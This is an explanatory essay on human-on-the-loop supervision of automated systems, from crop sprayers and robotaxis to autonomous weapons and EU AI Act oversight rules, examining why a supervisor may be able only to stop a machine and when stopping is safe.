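# Human-on-the-loop supervision: why the person watching an automated system may be unable to intervene

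## What does it mean for a person to be in, on or out of the loop?

With a human *in* the loop, a machine waits for a person's decision before it acts. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself unless the person supervising it intervenes. With the human *out of* the loop, it acts and nobody can supervise it or intervene. These terms developed in work on aircraft, power stations and remote-controlled vehicles, and are now used in military policy, research on automated driving and guidelines for artificial intelligence.

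Having a person on the loop seems a sensible compromise because it keeps the machine's speed and leaves someone there for emergencies. Whether that person can do anything useful in an emergency depends on details that the phrase "on the loop" doesn't specify.

### A control loop and the places in it

A control loop has a sensor, a controller and an actuator. In a heated room, the sensor is a thermometer, the controller is a thermostat that compares the reading with the temperature set on the dial, and the actuator is the boiler. The system is a loop because each action affects the next measurement, as when the boiler warms the room and the thermometer reading rises.

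Someone who feels cold, gets up and lights a fire does the job of all three parts. Someone who reads the thermometer and switches the boiler on or off by hand does only the controller's job. Someone who sets the dial to 20 degrees and goes back to a book has left the loop to run by itself, though they can still change the dial.

In *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) trace one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace. The patent covered automated control of aircraft and described situations in which a computer could direct the planes without involving the controller.

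The person with the dial is doing a very simple version of what engineers call supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define the term strictly in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council. One or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and effectors. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary of the results.

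Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. The supervisor monitors and makes small adjustments in quick cycles, returns to instructing more slowly after an intervention, and applies lessons to planning only at long intervals. In their account, intervening includes stopping one task and starting another, as well as taking emergency action by hand.

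Their simplest example is a lift. The doors close automatically, and an operator who sees a passenger about to step in presses a button to reopen them. This operator is on the loop, and the arrangement works because the operator is at the door, can recognise a passenger, and has a button that does what is needed. A nuclear power plant is much harder to supervise. Electronics trigger the emergency safeguards in extreme conditions, but the human supervisor must take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures entirely.

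### From "act if approved" to "act unless vetoed"

Between doing everything by hand and leaving everything to a machine there are many intermediate arrangements. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles and produced a ten-step scale that later writers took up widely. In the shortened form that became standard, it runs roughly like this:

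1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, then goes ahead.
7. It goes ahead and then always informs the person.
8. It goes ahead and informs the person only on request.
9. It goes ahead and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
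10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Level 5 puts a human in the loop and level 6 puts one on the loop. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to classify, because a person who learns of an action afterwards cannot veto it but may still be able to change what the machine does next. The scale also deals mostly with decisions, which are only part of what a machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore separated four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another. Its degree of automation is how much of the whole task the machine does across the stages. They also warned that automation changes human work and does not simply replace it, which matters here because watching a machine do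 a task is a different job from doing the task oneself.

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes more than it appears to, as an imaginary crop sprayer shows. The machine crosses a field at three metres per second with a boom 24 metres wide. Cameras on the boom are its sensors, a computer that distinguishes weeds from crop is its controller, and the nozzles are its actuators.

When a farmer is in the loop, an automated weed sprayer stops at each patch of suspected weeds, sends a picture to the farmer's tablet and waits for approval, so it sprays nothing if the farmer has fallen asleep. When the farmer is on the loop, the sprayer treats each patch without waiting, while the farmer follows its progress on the tablet and can interrupt. If the farmer falls asleep then, it sprays everything its computer classifies as a weed. When the farmer is out of the loop, the sprayer works in a field with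 no network coverage after the farmer has gone home, so the farmer can neither monitor nor interrupt it.

Now suppose the wind turns and begins to carry herbicide towards a neighbour's pond, and the sprayer has no wind sensor. The farmer in the loop gets a pause at every patch, but the picture on the tablet shows a weed and gives no information about the wind, so the farmer may well approve. The farmer on the loop has to notice the wind without any prompt, and in ten seconds of hesitation the sprayer travels 30 metres and passes over 720 square metres of field. If the farmer is out of the loop, the drift continues until the tank is empty.

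If the supervisor is absent or inattentive, an on-the-loop system is only as safe as the machine alone, whereas an in-the-loop system does nothing, which is often but not always harmless. Moving the person from in the loop to on the loop also lets the machine act without waiting for them, which is usually the reason for the change. But it makes the supervisor's work hard to observe, because someone who watches carefully for an hour and finds no reason to intervene leaves the same record as someone who dozed.

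### Weapons on the loop

Some of the most widely used definitions come from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, classifies robotic weapons by how much people are involved in their actions. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both by itself under the oversight of an operator who can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

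Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", and it included some weapons with a human on the loop, where supervision is so limited that they are effectively out-of-the-loop weapons. Even Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured lethal autonomous robots, had written that a human override would not be effective if the operator were merely a rubber stamp. The definition contains no threshold for "so limited", which is a weakness in a proposed legal category. But it seems right as a description of how supervision fails, because an override that nobody could use in practice does not make the weapon safer.

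The US Department of Defense issued its own policy, Directive 3000.09, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matches the department's terms to the loop terms. "Semi-autonomous" weapons correspond to a human in the loop, and "human-supervised autonomous" weapons to a human on the loop. "Autonomous" weapons correspond to a human out of the loop, but the department's term also includes the supervised kind, so a reader cannot tell from it whether anyone is watching the weapon.

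The 2012 directive let human-supervised weapons select and attack targets other than people, for local defence against attacks that were very fast or came in large numbers. Human Rights Watch compares these weapons to systems such as the Phalanx gun, which responds automatically to incoming missiles. Militaries put a human on the loop here because there is no time to approve each shot, but that also leaves the operator little time to veto one. Human Rights Watch also asked whether one operator in charge of a dozen such weapons would meet the directive's demand for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive did not define.

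A revision that took effect in January 2023 uses the term "operator-supervised" weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It drops the word "human" before "operator", but as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out, the new text defines an operator as a person, so the deletion seems to change little.

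Which label fits depends on the rules for using a system as well as its hardware. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Just Security's 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. A change in the rules alone would put the operator on the loop.

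### Drivers, and two meanings of "out of the loop"

In research on driving, the same three phrases mean something different. Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers, carmakers and officials from Europe, North America and Japan, disagreed fundamentally even among themselves about what "the loop" was. They settled on two criteria, physical control of the vehicle and monitoring of the driving situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel.

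Being in, on or out of the loop is a matter of degree. For example, a car that steers itself but passes continuous forces through the steering wheel keeps the driver partly in the loop.

The weapons definitions classify machines by what they may do without a person, while the driving definitions classify people by what they are doing at the moment. The same case can therefore be classified differently. If a car drives itself but asks for permission before it changes lanes, the driver is in the loop for lane changes under the weapons definitions, because the car waits for an answer, but on the loop at best under the driving definitions, because the driver has no physical control.

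Merat and colleagues say that monitoring requires more than looking, and they tie it to situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what they will do in the near future. For example, a driver perceives a ball rolling out between two parked cars, comprehends that it is a sign of a child and projects that the child will run after it. A driver who watches the road but only perceives the ball is attending without monitoring adequately.

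This leaves "out of the loop" with two meanings that writers often confuse. It can describe a design. If a car needs no supervision on a certain stretch of road, a passenger asleep in the driver's seat is out of the loop, as the designers intended. The phrase can also describe a person's condition. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a 2023 study of partly automated driving, uses this second meaning and defines it as a temporary disengagement from control and from monitoring. A driver can be in that condition one minute and out of it the next, with no change in the car.

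People who have to take over from an automated system they were watching perform worse, or act later, than people who were already in control. Researchers call this the "out-of-the-loop performance problem". Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, connect it with complacency and declining vigilance over time. They write that when the automation behaves unexpectedly, the operator may find it difficult to understand the system or to take back manual control.

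Merat and colleagues describe a case in which the two meanings may conflict. Some cars do not require supervision but do require the driver to respond to a request to take over. The driver is out of the loop by design, but the researchers suggest that the driver may have to stay on the loop to be ready for the request.

### Is there a loop at all?

The vocabulary spread from machines with sensors and motors to AI policy. According to *Let Me Take Over*, the European Union's expert group on AI listed human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and "human-in-command" among the mechanisms that can help achieve human oversight. In that setting, "the loop" may cover a system's entire life, from development to deployment and beyond.

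Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think that the loop metaphor no longer works. In a true control loop, information flows from the sensors and instructions flow back to the actuators. A typical AI decision system has no such return path. Software that scores loan applications, for example, takes data from many places and produces a decision, but nothing routinely goes back to the sources. A clerk who reviews the score is one step in a one-way process. Wilson and colleagues suspect that the everyday phrase "keep me in the loop" has added to the confusion, because it implies that a person will be informed but will not normally need to act. They accept that systems that keep learning from human feedback contain a real loop, but its purpose is training and it provides no oversight.

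They also object that the phrase reassures people without informing them. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and see legal incentives for it. Certain rights under the EU's data protection law, for example, apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may be able to avoid them by adding a nominal human reviewer. They cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

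The point about the missing return path applies well to loan scores and benefit decisions, but much less to sprayers, cars and missile defences, which sense the results of their own actions. Nor does it fit AI agents well, because an agent that runs a command, reads the output and chooses its next command has a return path. The survey is suggestive, but it measures average performance, and a supervisor's main job is to catch the rare bad case. None of these objections weakens the complaint about reassurance, which applies as much to a weapon with a real control loop as to a loan decision. Human Rights Watch had noticed something similar fourteen years earlier.

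The distinction between in and on the loop still works well for settling who has to notice trouble. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, calls a person a supervisor if they must spot the problem unprompted, and a decider if the machine is supposed to spot it and send a request. A person behind the wheel of a car that follows its lane automatically is a supervisor. A remote worker who answers a robotaxi's request to identify whether a traffic light is red or green is a decider.

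A decider can help only when the machine detects a problem, and the sprayer in the turning wind would never alert one. A supervisor can in principle catch errors that the machine does not detect, which is the best argument for having one, but this depends entirely on the supervisor's own attention and knowledge. Koopman also lists four other roles (operator, incident responder, standby and maintainer), and one person may hold several of them in a shift.

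The label "on the loop" doesn't indicate how much power the supervisor has. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Chiodo, Müller and colleagues use "trivial monitoring" for an on-the-loop arrangement in which the person can intervene only by stopping the process.

### What a successful intervention needs

Sheridan and Hennessy observed that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in a complex system at once. Ideally, they wrote, the system would supply the information needed for a decision and no more, present it as clearly as possible, alert the supervisor to conditions such as failures, and suggest courses of action or at least their likely results. To intervene, the supervisor must meet five requirements, and the farmer with the tablet can fail at any of them.

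1. **Noticing.** The farmer has to detect that the wind has turned, although the screen shows only weeds.
2. **Understanding.** The farmer has to know that there is a pond beyond the hedge and that the spray will reach it. Situation awareness covers this requirement and the one before it.
3. **Having a useful action available.** A pause button is enough for drifting herbicide. It would be little use if the trouble were a sprayer already sliding down a wet bank.
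4. **Being able to perform it.** If the remedy is to steer the machine out by hand, the farmer must still have the skill and a working connection.
5. **Doing so in time.** The action has to take effect before the herbicide reaches the water.

All five have to hold on the same occasion, so the intervention is much less reliable than any one of them. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the intervention would succeed about 59 times in a hundred. In practice they are not independent. A farmer who notices late has less time to work out what is wrong, and one who does not know about the pond may notice the wind and see no reason to act.

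## Why might a supervisor be able only to stop the machine?

A supervisor who has noticed and understood a problem still needs a useful way to respond. The farmer with the sprayer could intervene in five ways. Stopping means pressing pause. Vetoing means cancelling one action, such as spraying the next patch, while the machine carries on with the rest. Advising means giving the machine a fact, such as that the seedlings by the gate are sugar beet, and letting it decide what to do. Redirecting means giving it a different goal or route, such as one that leaves out the strip along the hedge. Taking over means driving it by hand.

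There is a simple argument that most people on the loop can really only do the first of these:

1. Each kind of intervention needs more knowledge than the one before. Stopping takes a suspicion that something is wrong, a veto takes knowledge of which action is wrong, advice takes a relevant fact that the machine lacks, redirecting takes a better plan, and taking over takes the right movement at every moment.
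2. Watching a machine gives a person little of this knowledge.
3. People can make good use only of the interventions they know enough for.
4. So stopping is what remains.

The claim that people need to know enough for what they do, lucky guesses aside, is hard to dispute. The claims about the order of the interventions and about how little a watcher learns are more open to doubt. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the stop button works and that pressing it helps.

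### Does stopping need the least knowledge?

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, puts interventions in a different order. He sorts them into six levels by the mental effort they take:

1. Interrupting the machine for a while, as when a driver pauses a self-parking car until a group of children has passed.
2. Taking over for a while, for example to drive through roadworks.
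3. Changing data, thresholds or rules for the present run, such as a lower speed through attractive countryside.
4. Making such a change as an experiment, to see what happens.
5. Making a change for some period in the future.
6. Changing several processes that affect one another, as when a householder delays several power-hungry jobs in a smart home until the sun is out.

Stopping again ranks lowest in Herrmann's levels of effort, but taking over comes second. A practised driver steers largely from routine, whereas someone who changes a threshold has to foresee what the change will do. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested them. Low effort also doesn't mean little knowledge, since a driver's routine takes years to learn. But the order seems right for people who have the skill, so taking over may be one of the easiest interventions for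 an expert and the hardest for a novice.

The role of advice varies just as much. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists judgments that remote staff may have to make for a robotaxi, including what a traffic signal is showing and whether the car can safely move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian. Remote staff may be able to tell the colour of a light at a glance, but deciding whether to move after the crash requires nearly everything that a driver on the spot would know. They can get even the simpler judgment wrong. In January 2024 a Waymo robotaxi went through a red light on a remote operator's incorrect command, and a moped rider who had a green light fell and slid. No injuries were reported.

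The supervisor also has to know when to stop the machine. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024), by a NASA researcher and airline-rated pilot, discusses automation that behaves wrongly without any sign that it is doing so. Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983 after it strayed from its route. It had strayed probably in part because the pilots had not recognised that the autopilot was still in "heading mode" and had never switched to "navigation mode". They could have overruled the autopilot at any time, but they had no reason to think they should.

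How sure a supervisor should be before stopping the machine depends on how much the stop costs compared with the harm it would prevent. If a stop costs *c* and would entirely prevent a harm costing *h*, it is worthwhile when the probability of that harm is greater than *c*/*h*. If a pause costs the farmer £50 in lost time and herbicide in the pond would cost £20,000, the farmer should stop when the chance of harm is greater than one in 400. If stopping a chemical process ruins a batch worth £10,000 to prevent the same £20,000 of harm, the operator should be at least 50 per cent sure. A poorly informed supervisor can rarely be that sure, and so can use a stop well only when it is cheap compared with the harm.

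### What watching leaves out

Doubts about how much a supervisor learns by watching go back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). The paper argues that automation may expand the problems with human operators that its designers hoped to remove. It deals mainly with process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from the flight deck.

Bainbridge describes designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to design the operator out. The designers' own mistakes then become a major source of trouble. They also leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and give little thought to supporting that work. The more advanced the control system, the more may depend on the operator who does these tasks. But the operator has lost the constant contact with the process that made them possible. Bainbridge presents this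 as a paradox, because automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control could do.

Contact with the process matters because operators build up a picture of it over time. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching and must suddenly act has minimal information to act on, and manual skills fade without use. Bainbridge reviewed and interpreted other people's studies, many of them small, so the paper is better as an explanation of the loss than as a measure of its size.

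One argument concludes that some supervision is impossible in principle. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, take more variables into account and apply more exact criteria. To check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, a person would have to do the same work at the same speed, and if a person could do that, the computer would be unnecessary.

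A controller that adjusts 40 valves ten times a second makes 400 decisions a second, so a person who can check one decision a second will check one in 400. Slowing down the display doesn't help, because the process keeps running at full speed. The supervisor can therefore judge only at a more general level whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. Even that judgement may be unreliable. If the designers gave the computer these decisions because human judgement was not good enough, human judgement is a doubtful standard for accepting or rejecting them.

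This argument is convincing about checking individual decisions, but less so about checking results. A person can see that a car is heading for a wall without recalculating its steering, and many answers, such as a completed sudoku, are easier to check than to find. The argument also assumes that the computer is better at the job. If a company automates a task only because a computer is cheaper, a person may be able to check the computer's work.

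Results appear late, though. Bainbridge points out that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it. An autopilot may hold an aircraft level while ice builds up on one wing, so the crew see level flight until the autopilot can no longer compensate. To let the operator check the computer's decisions, Bainbridge proposes making the computer decide by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. That would work, but it gives up some of the speed people wanted from automation.

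### If in doubt, shut it down?

A supervisor who shuts the machine down can diagnose the fault afterwards. Bainbridge accepts this where shut-down is simple and cheap, and says that it should then happen automatically. But someone must stabilise a process that is too complex or costly to shut down, or that cannot simply stop, like an aircraft in the air.

What the operator can do then depends on how quickly the process fails. If it can run for several minutes without harm, the operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If it can fail within seconds, as a pressurised water reactor can, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. Bainbridge says engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. At intermediate speeds, operators may be able to gain time with responses they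 have practised so often on a realistic simulator that they hardly need to think.

When stopping is simple and causes little disruption, an automatic device can usually do it. A supervisor with only a stop button can still help in these cases by noticing a reason to stop that the machine's sensors miss, such as the change in wind direction in the farmer's example. The button doesn't solve the problem if stopping is difficult and disruptive.

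### Where standing still is safe

A safe state is a condition in which people can leave a machine without it causing harm. Some machines are in a safe state whenever they stand still, but others can stand still safely only in certain places or for a certain time.

| Machine | What happens after a stop | Is standing still a safe state? |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyor | The belt and its load stay where they are | Nearly always |
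| Car in traffic | The car blocks a lane and other drivers have to avoid it | In a car park, yes; on an unlit motorway, no |
| Ship | It takes a long way to slow down, then drifts with wind and current | For a while in open water; not near rocks |
| Aircraft | It cannot stand still in the air | No, it has to land first |

Even a conveyor is not always safe to stop, for instance if it carries bread through a hot oven. The ship is the easiest of the four to misjudge, because stopping its engines also limits the crew's ability to steer. A rudder works by deflecting the water that flows past it, so a ship that has lost its speed has also lost most of its steering. An aircraft's supervisor has no equivalent of a stop button, although a drone with rotors can hover until its battery runs low.

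Engineers can make stopping safer, and the law sometimes requires them to. The EU's Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) requires manufacturers to build lifting machinery so that a load cannot creep dangerously or fall unexpectedly when the operator stops the machine or the power fails. Lifts that serve fixed landings must not stop so sharply that they harm the occupants. If the lift stops between landings and someone could fall out, the doors must stay closed. The person who stops a hoist can therefore know very little, because the designers have already planned for what happens when it stops.

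### A car that should have stayed where it was

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then moved again, injuring her further. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian at about 35 km/h and knocked her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped with her underneath, 1.78 seconds after it hit her. It started moving again about a twentieth of a second later.

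The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so it pulled the car over, out of the traffic. The industry calls the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", which means only a stable stopped condition that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash. The car dragged the pedestrian about six metres at up to 12 km/h. The software never recognised that someone was trapped. The car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact because the software had detected a slipping wheel. Otherwise, it might have gone on for as much as 30 metres.

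Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. If connecting took the full five seconds, they had less than four seconds left to understand the situation and act, and their video was slightly delayed.

Cruise had nobody watching the car continuously, so the crash is poor evidence about attentive supervisors, although Koopman thinks a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact as well. The crash is much better evidence about what counts as a safe state. The car had stopped in its lane and then tried to pull over to the kerb, which is normally a safer place to stop. That evening it should have stayed in the lane, because the pedestrian was underneath it and the software had failed to register this. Koopman recommends that a car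 establish where every vulnerable person is, including under the car, before it moves at all, and considers a short wait for remote help after a collision worth the delay to traffic.

Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software so that they would remain stationary in a similar case (Krisher, 2023, *GM’s Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*). The company estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

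But cars that stay put can block traffic. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise's designers to make the car pull over so readily, and a later blackout in San Francisco left driverless cars standing at junctions. No fixed rule about where to stop will be right every time, so even the simplest intervention can depend on knowing what is around or under the machine.

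### Could the supervisor even stop it?

In *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen make the stronger claim that being on the loop "will almost certainly not" enable anyone to pause, reflect, question a machine's course and stop it. They contrast this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet air defence officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of a nuclear attack was a false alarm.

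Three of their seven points apply to stopping the machine. Many automated systems are so fast and complex that nobody has time to challenge them. Supervisors who work remotely also face network delays and lack information that the sensors don't capture. And people get bored watching a machine that runs by itself, so they may miss the moment to act.

Leins and Kaspersen also argue that no single person can understand all the sensors, data and software in a complex system, and that very few people can examine code while it is running. This is probably true, and it is a reason to doubt that a supervisor can make finer interventions. But a supervisor could still stop the machine, just as a train passenger can pull the emergency cord without knowing how the brakes work. They also predict that automation will erode the skills needed to understand complex systems. Someone without those skills could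 still stop the machine, but will be worse at judging when to do it.

Their remaining point is that the people with access to these systems are a narrow group who may not represent those affected, and that commercial pressure can mean nobody listens to them. Supervisors' ability to stop a machine depends a great deal on whether they have the authority to do so, and little on how representative they are. An employee who expects a reprimand for each unnecessary stop may in practice be unable to stop the machine.

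Speed, distance, boredom and lack of authority are good reasons to expect that supervisors will often fail to stop a machine in time. But the essay gives no evidence of how often they fail, which it would need to justify "almost certainly". The claim is plausible for software that acts in milliseconds and much less so for a sprayer moving at three metres per second.

Petrov's case also supports a slightly different conclusion, that dangerous machines should be made to wait for a person. Leins and Kaspersen call him a human in the loop and say he had 30 minutes to decide. The warning system only informed Petrov, who declined to treat the warning as real, and no missiles were launched. We can therefore learn little from his case about whether someone could have halted a machine that was already acting. Leins and Kaspersen would prefer to ask first whether automation is the right choice, and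 to involve a range of experts throughout a system's life.

### The stop button in European law

EU lawmakers have been more hopeful about supervisors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment and some AI in products that already need safety approval. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems so that overseers can "disregard, override or reverse the output". Overseers must also be able "to intervene in the operation" of the system or interrupt it "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that lets it come to a halt "in a safe state". These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

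The reference to a safe state matters because cutting the power would not make a ship near rocks safe. But the word "or" seems to allow a provider to satisfy the clause on intervention with a stop button alone, without any finer control. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, goes further. In the version that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, it calls for mechanisms to help overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene".

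Article 14 does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed it. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system for a sensitive use that is on the market before 2 December 2027 will generally have to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

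Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to many of the machines that are hardest to stop safely. The amended Act, as published on EUR-Lex, applies only a few of its articles to AI in products covered by a list of sector laws, and Article 14 is not one of them. The list includes the laws on cars, marine equipment and civil aviation, and Orrick reports that the Omnibus has added machinery. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules, so a requirement like Article 14 may still apply to aircraft.

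For autonomous mobile machinery, lawmakers may have intended the supervisor to do little more than stop the machine. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, describes the "supervisory control function" in the Machinery Regulation as a way for a supervisor to receive information remotely and stop the machine safely. This makes some sense, because a person with a poor view of a field and full remote control of a heavy machine could do more damage than one with only a stop button.

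### Who takes the blame

Giving someone a stop button can also affect who is blamed after an accident. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame falls on a person who had little control. Elish argues that the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility for an automated system's failure, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside.

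A supervisor who can only stop the machine is very exposed to blame. After any accident, an investigator can ask why they did not press the button. "I had no sign that anything was wrong" sounds like an excuse even when it is true, because the button formally gives them control.

Koopman sees the same risk for remote assistants, and illustrates it by changing one detail of the Cruise crash. If the car had waited, and a worker in Arizona had told it to pull over and then missed the signs that it was dragging someone, most people would have blamed that worker at least in part. Yet remote assistants have a poorer sense of the situation than someone in the car, may have to decide quickly, and work over connections that can lag or drop out.

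Koopman is equally worried that nobody will be responsible. Companies say that their assistants only give advice and that the computer is the driver, and some US states make the computer responsible for breaking road rules, so no person has to answer for a careless instruction. He would prefer to hold the manufacturer accountable for negligent driving whenever the computer is in charge, including when it accepts bad advice.

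That seems fairer than blaming whoever was nearest, but it should not excuse every supervisor. Someone who had a clear view, a working brake and enough time, but was watching a film, deserves part of the blame. The term "moral crumple zone" fits when a supervisor could not have intervened successfully for reasons outside their control, such as a screen that did not show the danger or a connection that was too slow.

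### When stopping is enough, and when more is possible

Stopping is enough for a great many machines, so a supervisor who can do nothing else is often in a better position than the stop-only argument suggests. A safe halt gives people time to deal with the problem. Once the sprayer is standing in the field, the farmer can walk over, check the wind direction and look behind the hedge to find out what they couldn't tell from the tablet. They can then redirect the machine or drive it home. A stop button alone can be very useful if the halt is safe and someone better informed can follow it up.

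A supervisor who can only stop the machine may be reluctant to do so. Herrmann notes that an emergency stop may mean a costly interruption and a slow restart, and that people therefore tend to let a process run even when they have doubts about it. Each decision to let it run may be reasonable given how little they know, but they may still fail to stop the machine when it is most important to do so.

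Better controls might also let the supervisor do more than stop the machine. Albrecht Schmidt and Thomas Herrmann proposed "intervention interfaces" in 2017, and Herrmann has since developed the idea as "intervenability". They use "intervention" to mean an action that temporarily changes an automated process, after which the machine resumes its normal behaviour. This is narrower than the usual meaning and excludes an emergency stop that shuts the system down.

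The main example is a self-parking car that is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver could take the wheel and park by hand. The driver could also stand between the car and the tree so that the sensors detect an obstacle, tell the car to change direction farther from obstacles just this once, or press a button at each point where it should turn. In these last three cases, the car still does most of the parking.

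Herrmann's other example is the automatic emergency brake in lorries. Cars joining a motorway sometimes cut in so closely that the system brakes when the driver does not want it to. Some drivers switch the system off at such places and forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a preset time, after which it reactivates and signals that it has done so. The driver can then avoid the unwanted braking without having to remember to switch the system back on.

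A full intervention interface would show the supervisor selected parts of what the machine is doing, suggest possible steps and make each step quick to start, end and undo. It would also always show whether the supervisor or the machine is in control. This counters the claim that finer interventions always need more knowledge, because choosing a suitable option from a short list is easier than devising one. The supervisor also needs less certainty to choose an option that is easy to undo, just as they need less certainty to stop the machine when stopping causes little disruption.

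No one yet knows how well an intervention interface would work. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has built a complete one, only single controls such as the party mode on a heating system or the knob on an office coffee machine that adds water to one cup. Experiments are difficult because the interface is meant for exceptional problems that researchers can't easily predict or reproduce. Many of his examples also involve slow processes that leave room for mistakes, and in the parking example the driver is close enough to see the tree.

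Herrmann insists that the driver should know why the car is heading for the soil. A camera may be dirty, or the software may ignore the ground around trees, and the driver should respond differently in each case. An interface could report the dirty camera, but it could hardly warn about the soil if its designers had never considered it. Similarly, a button marked "leave out this strip" is useful only to a farmer who knows there is a pond behind the hedge.

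## What must a supervisor know about the machine's surroundings?

The farmer knows about the pond from years of working the land around it. Suppose the farmer goes into hospital and a contractor supervises the sprayer from an office 200 kilometres away. The contractor has looked after dozens of sprayers of this model and knows better than the farmer what each warning on the tablet means. Both would see the same pictures from the boom, but the pictures don't show the pond, the beehives a neighbour puts out in May or the gap in the hedge that children use on their way home from school.

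The contractor knows how the machine works, including what it can sense, what its controls do and how it tends to fail. This knowledge is much the same in every field, and people can learn it in a training centre. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening now, such as which nozzle has blocked or where the wind is coming from. The contractor gets it from the screen, and it goes out of date within minutes or even seconds. The contractor lacks familiarity with the environment, the lasting knowledge of a place, its rules and its usual events. This takes a long time to gain and stays useful for years, but is much less useful elsewhere.

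Familiarity helps people notice trouble as well as deal with it, because an event is unusual only compared with what usually happens. Someone who knows that a neighbour always eats lunch in the gateway can guess that a pickup there at noon may be his, but that one there at two in the morning may belong to someone stealing diesel. A stranger wouldn't know about the neighbour's habit, even with a perfectly clear picture of the pickup.

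The shipping industry treats knowledge of the ship and knowledge of the local waters as separate qualifications. A captain who has commanded the same ship for ten years still takes a pilot on board to enter many ports, because the pilot, who may never have seen the ship before, knows the local currents, sandbanks and traffic. On the bridge, the two can combine their knowledge, and both can look out of the window.

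### The operator's running picture

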